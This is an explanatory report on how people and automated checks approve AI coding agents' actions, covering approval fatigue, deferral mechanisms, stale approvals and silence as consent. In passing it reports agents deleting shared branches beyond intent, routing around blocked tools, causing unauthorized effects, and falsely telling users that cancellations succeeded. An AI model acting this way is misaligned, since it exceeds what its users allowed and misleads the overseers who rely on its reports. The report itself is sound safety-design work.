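The 97% approval rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that anyone is careless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users click without reading. Its other figures fit that view. About 62% of users have turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that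 can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off.

Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, a much higher rate than for individual actions.

The buttons may explain part of the difference. The refusal on a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. This is closer to "not yet" than to "no", because the agent revises the plan and proposes it again. Some of the 39% were probably users who liked most of the plan. Refusing a command without a comment stops the work, so it is more disruptive for the user.

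Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which may tell reviewers little even if they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

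Developers also seem to care more about whether the agent is doing the right task than about individual commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky command. A plan is the natural place to catch the first problem. People who ask for a plan presumably mean to read it, so they may already be more careful than the average user.

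Approving plans can't fully replace approving actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the local copies. A one-line plan to delete old branches would have looked fine.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since these may only reflect fatigue. The same problem arises when a tired user clicks "Don't ask again", because the tool then treats that click as a lasting preference.

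### One dangerous command per session

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

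Testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed allow a full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, so human review added almost nothing for these testers and commands.

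Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alert fatigue, and the automated check showed no such decline. However, Anthropic doesn't report how the timing of the swap was chosen or how many testers had reached 50 prompts. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, part of the decline could reflect who was still answering rather than fatigue.

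The low overall rate is also hard to apply to real work. Testers in an artificial environment could reasonably assume it held nothing worth protecting, and they would lose nothing by approving. Developers working on their own company's database have more reason to check. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual, so the rate in real work could be higher or lower. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment also can't show whether people become more careful after a scare.

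It is also unclear how many harmless commands the testers refused. A reviewer who blocked 13.6% of all commands without reading them would get the same score. Anthropic's earlier post does report this figure for the automated check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, more than the 11% it missed in the experiment.

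Anthropic studied its own product and published the results to justify a change it was making. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), software developer Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Independent evidence gives some support to the human half of the result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants approved each action themselves, relied on an automated reviewer, or wrote their own rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching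 actions when asked. Writing rules in advance is therefore not an easy way to avoid the problem of inattention.

### Did testers need more time, or did they not notice?

One explanation for the 86% is that testers had doubts about commands they didn't understand, but approved them because they were in the middle of a task and refusing might have stopped the work. If so, they might have deferred many of the dangerous commands if they'd had a "later" button. The other explanation is that testers had stopped reading, so they had no doubts and would have clicked "yes" whatever other buttons they had.

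Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how many of the testers who approved the command had doubts about it, because it had no deferral option and there is no published record of what testers noticed. If one in ten of those 910 testers had doubted the command, pressed a "later" button and then reached the right answer, testers would have caught 234 commands, or 22%. To match the automated check, 794 of the 910, or 87%, would have had to do the same.

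That seems unlikely, given users' own reports. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, and 21% often did so for requests to read sensitive files, such as those containing passwords.

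Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review: 70% often did so, against 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. The figures are self-reported and the sample wasn't representative, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

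The survey also suggests a third explanation: some people have decided not to read the prompts. Under the cost rule, with the values from the folder example, approving is best whenever the risk is below 4%. A developer who believes that one command in a thousand is harmful would therefore be right to approve without deferring. They would press "later" only if something in the prompt raised their estimate, which again requires reading it.

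A missing "later" button was probably not the main problem, although it may have mattered to some testers. A better experiment would give the button to a random half of the testers and ask everyone afterwards what the dangerous command would have done. Testers who approved it but could describe the danger may have needed more time or a better way to object. Those who couldn't remember the danger had probably not noticed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an independent experiment that collected 960 decisions from 80 people using four prompt designs. Those participants could also only approve or deny.

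### Designs that support attention

If inattention is the main problem, the obvious response is to help people pay attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than anyone can read, so approval becomes a habit. People also lose the skills they need to judge the work because the agent now does it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, hasty approvals may teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the problem worse.

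Their paper collects designs that might help, mostly from earlier research on automation. Several involve timing:

- **Delay and choice:** users decide whether and when to see the AI's answer, so that they can think about the problem first.
- **Batch review:** the agent finishes a sensible unit of work and then shows all the changes together.
- **Action gating:** the agent must get explicit verification before a consequential step, and may offer alternatives instead of a single proposal.
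- **Planted errors:** the employer inserts known mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them, and a miss can trigger a break or a change of task.

Batch review comes closest to a deferral option, although the designer postpones the decisions and the reviewer doesn't have to notice anything first. It suits file edits, which programmers can usually undo, but not the deletion of a database. It also makes each review larger, and 55% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already found large changes difficult to review.

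An employer could plant errors to find out which reviewers had stopped reading, much as Anthropic's experiment did. But on that experiment's figures, a break that made a tired reviewer as alert as a fresh one would raise the share of dangerous commands caught from about 5% to about 17%. That is a big improvement, but the reviewer would still miss most of them, so breaks would have to be combined with fewer prompts or prompts that are easier to understand.

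Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of this on people who supervise agents, and they acknowledge some drawbacks. Tracking how long workers spend on each prompt is a form of surveillance, and workers may learn to satisfy the measure without reading the prompts. Users may also dislike designs that slow them down. Still, it is hard to dispute the paper's broader argument that attention is scarce and designers should save it for decisions that need judgment. That argument also allows for automated checks as a supplement to human review.

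### When automated checks became the default

The industry has made automated checks the usual way to review a coding agent's actions. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" setting for new users on May 22, 2026, and a week later made automated review the recommended default, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, and later extended that default to its other plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

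*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated check at OpenAI that reviews actions a person would otherwise have to approve. With the check, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions, 720 would have prompted the user under manual approval. The check approves 713 of these and denies seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asks the user after the other three.

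The evidence on safety in real use is encouraging but weak. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions and predate the change of default.

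It is much easier to consider three prompts carefully than 720, and each of the three is more likely to need careful thought. A "later" button might therefore be more useful now than it was under manual approval. But someone who rarely sees a prompt may have lost track of what the agent is doing. Published measurements of how well people judge the remaining prompts are hard to find. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

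Claude Code's automated mode also has something like a shelved list. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another route, and the action appears under "Recently blocked", where the user can approve it later. The software fills this list, so the user doesn't have to notice a problem at the time but does have to open the list later. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

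Users can also postpone an action before the agent proposes it. If they write "wait until I review before deploying", the check should block any attempt to deploy until they lift the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. This lets people set the return condition at the start of the work, before repeated prompts make them less attentive. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, and can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a standing rule that denies the action until somebody removes the rule.

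## Keeping an AI agent's request open

Approval prompts in coding tools such as Claude Code have no "later" button, but developers can make an AI agent pause before a single action and wait hours or weeks for an answer. Most tools for this leave the action undone if nobody answers, though at least one lets the developer count silence as approval. Late approval is a harder problem, because an action the agent proposed on Monday may have different effects by Wednesday.

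### What the software has to save

Suppose an agent cleaning up a company's customer database asks to delete 4,200 accounts that nobody has used for two years. If the reviewer answers two days later, perhaps after a restart, the software needs to have saved the exact action in full detail, the agent's work so far, and a unique label that connects the answer to this request in order to resume.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, saves all this as a "run state", according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*. The builder's application can store the state in a database, load it once the reviewer has decided, and continue the same run. For long waits, OpenAI recommends also storing a version marker, because the model, its instructions or its tools may change in the meantime. If a colleague updated the deletion tool during the wait so that it erased accounts permanently instead of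 hiding them, the reviewer's approval would trigger a different action under the same name.

The software also has to avoid repeating finished steps. LangGraph, a library for building agents, saves the agent's place but restarts the current step when the answer arrives. If that step had emailed a warning to 4,200 customers before it paused, they would all get a second email. LangChain, the company that develops the library, recommends placing such actions after the pause or in a separate step. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes another solution, for agents that write code to call their tools. The software reruns the code from the start, but takes the results of finished calls from a log and runs only the newly approved call.

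The reviewer needs a record too. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends saving the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences before notifying anyone. The record matters more when the reviewer can defer, because someone who opens the request two days later may not remember what the agent was doing.

### Claude Code's defer decision

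Claude Code lets builders attach small programs, called hooks, that run before the agent's actions. As Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains, a hook can allow the action, deny it, ask the user or defer. A deferral works like this:

1. The agent tries to use a tool, and the hook returns "defer".
2. The tool doesn't run. The agent's turn ends, and the action stays pending in the saved session.
3. The builder's application reads the details of the action and shows them to the reviewer in its own interface.
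4. The application resumes the session, and the same action triggers the hook again.
5. The hook now allows the action, denies it or defers it again.

The typical use is for a question from the agent to the user, but the same steps work for a risky command.

A deferred request has no timeout, and a hook can defer any number of times. But Claude Code deletes saved sessions after 30 days by default, so a request that nobody answers by then never runs, which in practice amounts to a denial.

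If several hooks give different answers, deny outranks defer, defer outranks ask, and ask outranks allow. For example, if a security team's hook defers all deletions, a developer can't end the wait by adding a hook that allows them.

Deferral works only in non-interactive mode, in which another program starts Claude Code and reads its output. In an interactive session, Claude Code logs a warning and ignores the decision to defer.

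Claude Code also ignores "defer" when the agent attempts several actions at once. Each action then goes through the normal permission rules, and if those are loose, it may run immediately even though the hook returned "defer". This is a serious weakness in deferral as a safeguard, because the agent determines how many actions it attempts at once.

Claude Code doesn't restore most permission modes when a session resumes, so the builder has to set the mode again. If the application resumes the session with a new message before the reviewer has decided, the agent answers the message without running the action. Anthropic therefore advises resuming without a message until the hook returns "allow" or "deny".

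Sometimes the tool is no longer available when the session resumes. In that case, older versions of Claude Code dropped the pending action if someone sent a new message. Current versions keep it pending and block new messages until somebody restores the tool or explicitly drops the action. This is safer because a new message can no longer discard a request by accident.

### What happens if nobody answers

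The comparison also includes Apache Airflow and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Airflow is open-source software that companies use to schedule data jobs. It has a simple approval step and a newer review process for the output of AI agents. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and it lets those tools request input from the user.

| System | Answers offered | If nobody answers |
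|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's defer decision | Allow, deny, defer again | No timeout, but the session is gone after 30 days by default |
| Airflow approval step | Approve, reject | Waits indefinitely unless the builder sets a timeout, then takes a preset answer or fails |
| Airflow agent review | Approve, reject, request changes | Waits indefinitely unless the builder sets a timeout, then fails |
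| Cloudflare Workflows | Approve, reject | Fails after 24 hours by default; the builder can choose up to 365 days |
| LangGraph | Chosen by the builder, often approve or reject | Waits indefinitely |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Approve or reject, once or always | The saved run waits until the application resumes it |
| MCP | Accept, decline, cancel | Up to the tool's server, which must not assume an answer will come |

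In most of these systems, the action doesn't happen if nobody answers. Apache Airflow's approval step is an exception. According to its source code, the builder can choose which answer applies when time runs out, and "Approve" is a valid choice. Approving by default may be reasonable for a harmless daily report that shouldn't stop because somebody missed an email. For the 4,200 accounts, it would let the deletion go ahead while the reviewer was on holiday.

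For high-risk actions, AWS recommends that if the first reviewer doesn't respond in time, the request should go to someone else or end in a safe fallback, usually blocking the action. It also warns against having no timeout, because the agent may then wait forever.

After a timeout that looks like a denial, the reviewer may still be asked again. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* explains that a task fails when its review times out, but builders can set failed tasks to retry. With one optional setting, the retry reproduces the earlier work and shows the reviewer the first unanswered round.

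Builders can easily get timeouts wrong, and Cloudflare's documentation is inconsistent about them. According to *Events and parameters*, a timeout causes an error that stops the workflow unless the builder's code catches it. Its example of code that catches the error prints "No approval received, proceeding with default action". A sample in the human-in-the-loop guide expects a timeout to return an empty result. Another sample in that guide waits seven days for approval of an expense claim, then processes the claim without checking that an approval arrived. This is harmless if a timeout causes an error, but if it returns an empty result, the software processes a claim that nobody approved. These are only samples, but builders often copy them.

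The "cancel" response in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) comes closest to a standard "later" answer. According to MCP's *Elicitation* (2026), a user who closes the window or presses Escape has cancelled rather than declined, and the server might repeat the request later. Treating a dismissal as neither yes nor no is sensible. But "cancel" also covers a browser that failed to load, so it doesn't show whether anyone saw the question, just as an automatic STANDBY doesn't show a controller whether a pilot has read the message.

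In July 2026, MCP also changed how it handles waiting. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that servers used to contact the user in the middle of a request. Now the server ends the request and returns its questions, along with a block of data in which it has saved its place. The user's software then sends the request again with the answers and the same block of data.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that this block include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digital fingerprint of the original request. These stop anyone from using the answer much later, for another user or for a different action. A server that also needs to stop anyone from using it twice has to add its own check. The short expiry protects against outdated approvals but makes long deferrals difficult. An answer that arrived after two days would probably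 be too late, and the server would have to ask again.

### A database change approved two days late

Suppose the reviewer puts off the account deletion at 10 a.m. on Monday and approves it at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. In the meantime, 60 of the 4,200 customers have logged in again, and another 35 accounts have passed the two-year mark. The result depends on how the agent wrote the command:

| Saved command | Accounts deleted on Wednesday | Problem |
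|---|---|---|
| Delete the 4,200 accounts on this list | 4,200 | 60 active customers lose their accounts |
| Delete every account unused for two years | 4,175 | The reviewer never saw 35 of them |

With the fixed list, the facts have changed since the agent asked, and under the general rule, the command does something the reviewer didn't approve.

Real products have had similar flaws. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five cases, an approval stayed valid after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed since it was given. Software therefore has to check both that the facts still hold and that the action is the one the reviewer approved.

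A simple method is to give the database a version number that rises with every change, and to refuse the deletion if the number has changed since Monday. But a customer who updates a phone number also changes the version, so in a busy database this would block almost every late approval. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, with an agent that is trying to put a saved copy of some data into use. A routine audit update changes the copy's version but leaves the copy safe to use, while a failed validation changes the version and may make the copy unsafe. A version check stops the agent in both cases, but a check of the facts that affect safety, such as whether the copy is still valid, stops it only after the failed validation.

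In the database example, the software should check which of the approved accounts are still unused. It would then delete 4,140 accounts, leaving out the 60 returning customers and the 35 new cases.

An approval for 4,200 deletions probably covers deleting only 4,140, because each deletion here is independent, though this is debatable. An approval to transfer money between two bank accounts wouldn't cover only part of the transfer, because taking the money out of one account without adding it to the other is worse than doing nothing. If carrying out only part of an action could cause harm, the software should ask the reviewer again.

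The check also has to be part of the change itself. If the software checks the accounts and starts deleting them five seconds later, a customer could log in between the two steps. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the service that makes the change requires an approval that, at that moment, is still current and matches the exact effect. In the tests, services with this protection refused changes whose approval had lapsed after an earlier check had passed.

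Telling the agent to be careful is unlikely to be enough. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, when nothing signalled that an approval had changed, all five AI systems usually completed their tasks but caused unauthorized effects, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. This is a strong reason to build the check for changed approvals into the database.

Some agent tools already address part of the problem. LangChain advises builders to look up prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause. Airflow can save a fingerprint of the output that a reviewer commented on. If a retry produces a different output, Airflow discards the old comments and prompts the reviewer again.

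How long an approval stays valid depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. With about 30 customers returning a day, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that somebody on the list comes back within ten minutes, so even a prompt approval needs checking. After 30 days, when Claude Code would delete the session, about 900 customers would have returned, more than a fifth of the list. The same period might be safe for a folder that nobody has opened for a year.

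### What the agent should do while it waits

Waiting used to take up computing capacity. In older versions of Airflow, a task under review occupied a worker and by default checked for an answer every ten seconds. Since version 3.3, a waiting task occupies no worker. Resuming can still cost money, because the model has to load the conversation again. In an example in Anthropic's documentation, resuming a long session after 90 minutes costs an estimated $1.14. The delay to the work is usually a bigger problem than this expense.

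An agent that stops work while it waits for a reviewer's answer can't make things worse, and stopping is the right choice when all its other work depends on that answer. But if it also has 20 unrelated bugs to fix and the answer takes two days, stopping wastes those two days.

The agent can do other work while it waits. In the toolkit Agno, for example, a paused task doesn't hold up other tasks in the same session, though Agno's *Human-in-the-Loop Continuations* leaves it to the builder to coordinate tasks that depend on the answer. The agent's other work can change the facts behind the pending request. If it merges duplicate accounts while the deletion is pending, one of the 4,200 may now contain an active customer's orders. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines this kind of problem in systems that keep adjusting themselves between approval and action. The approvals it studies come from a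 language model, but a person's approval can go out of date in the same way.

The agent could also propose a reversible version, such as hiding the accounts for 30 days before deleting them. Suppose this reduces the cost of a wrong approval from 100 to 10, because staff can restore an account. With the other values from the folder example unchanged, deferring is then best under the cost rule only when the chance of harm is between 40% and 60%, instead of between 4% and 60%. The reviewer can therefore approve requests with a 4% to 40% chance of harm at once instead of deferring them.

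But hiding an account still locks the customer out, so the agent shouldn't do it without permission. While it waits, it can make a backup, write the commands to restore the accounts and test the deletion on a copy.

Finally, the agent can ask again. Cloudflare's guide has a sample that sends a reminder after four hours and contacts a manager after 24. In the database example, the reviewer would get the reminder at 2 p.m. on Monday, and the manager would hear about the request at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, a day before the approval. One reminder and a second person seem reasonable. More reminders would add to alert fatigue and might wear the reviewer down into approving. New information, such as the return of 60 of the customers, is a better reason to ask again.

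Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the AI model it trains, also recognizes that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks. It says Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as making its choices clear and reversible, and should keep working productively in the meantime. But Claude should be especially careful about destructive actions, because the moment before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. For the database, this suggests that Claude should continue with other work and leave the accounts alone until someone answers.

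The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on limits that people set in advance. An agent works within an agreed scope, which includes a time or condition after which it must stop unless somebody explicitly reauthorizes it. Under that rule, if nobody responds, the whole task eventually stops. Both companies revise these documents, so the details may change.

### Do models treat silence as consent?

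When software holds an action, the model can't release it by treating silence as approval. But agents often have other ways to get the same result. If the deletion tool is on hold, an agent might run a database command directly, much as Claude Code's agent looks for another route when the automated check blocks it. So how the model interprets an unanswered request still matters.

Published tests of whether models treat silence or a deferred answer as consent are hard to find. The closest is *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to cancel subscriptions for users and the company responds by offering a discount or a pause. When users hadn't ruled out such offers in advance, the agents accepted an offer in 168 of 1,343 attempts, or about 13%. Four models accounted for all or nearly all of these acceptances. Among them, Gemma-4-E2B accepted every time and Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B accepted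 84% of the time.

These four models treated the lack of a "no" as permission, even though the users had asked for something else. But nobody had asked the users about the offers, so no request was pending. The models are also fairly small, so the result is weak evidence of how the strongest agents behave.

Another result from the same benchmark may matter more for deferral. In 184 of the 440 attempts where the company obstructed cancellation and the agent failed to cancel, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. One very small model made 108 of these false reports. An agent that reported a pending deletion as finished would do similar damage, because the reviewer would have no reason to return to the request.

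*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) includes a set of instructions under which an agent that guards personal data must treat silence as a denial. While it waits, the agent may reply only that it is awaiting confirmation. The instructions contain several other safeguards, so it isn't clear how much this rule contributes by itself.

LangChain warns builders that when people approve actions in a separate system, someone who returns to the agent may not have approved anything. The software should look up the decision and, if it is still pending, pause again.

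A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could have an agent propose a risky action and then give it no reply, a message such as "I'll look at this later", an answer to a different question, or a clear approval. The agent would also have a second tool that could produce the same effect, and the researchers would count how often it acted in each case. They could also give half of the agents a deadline to test whether pressure to finish makes an agent more likely to treat a postponement as approval.
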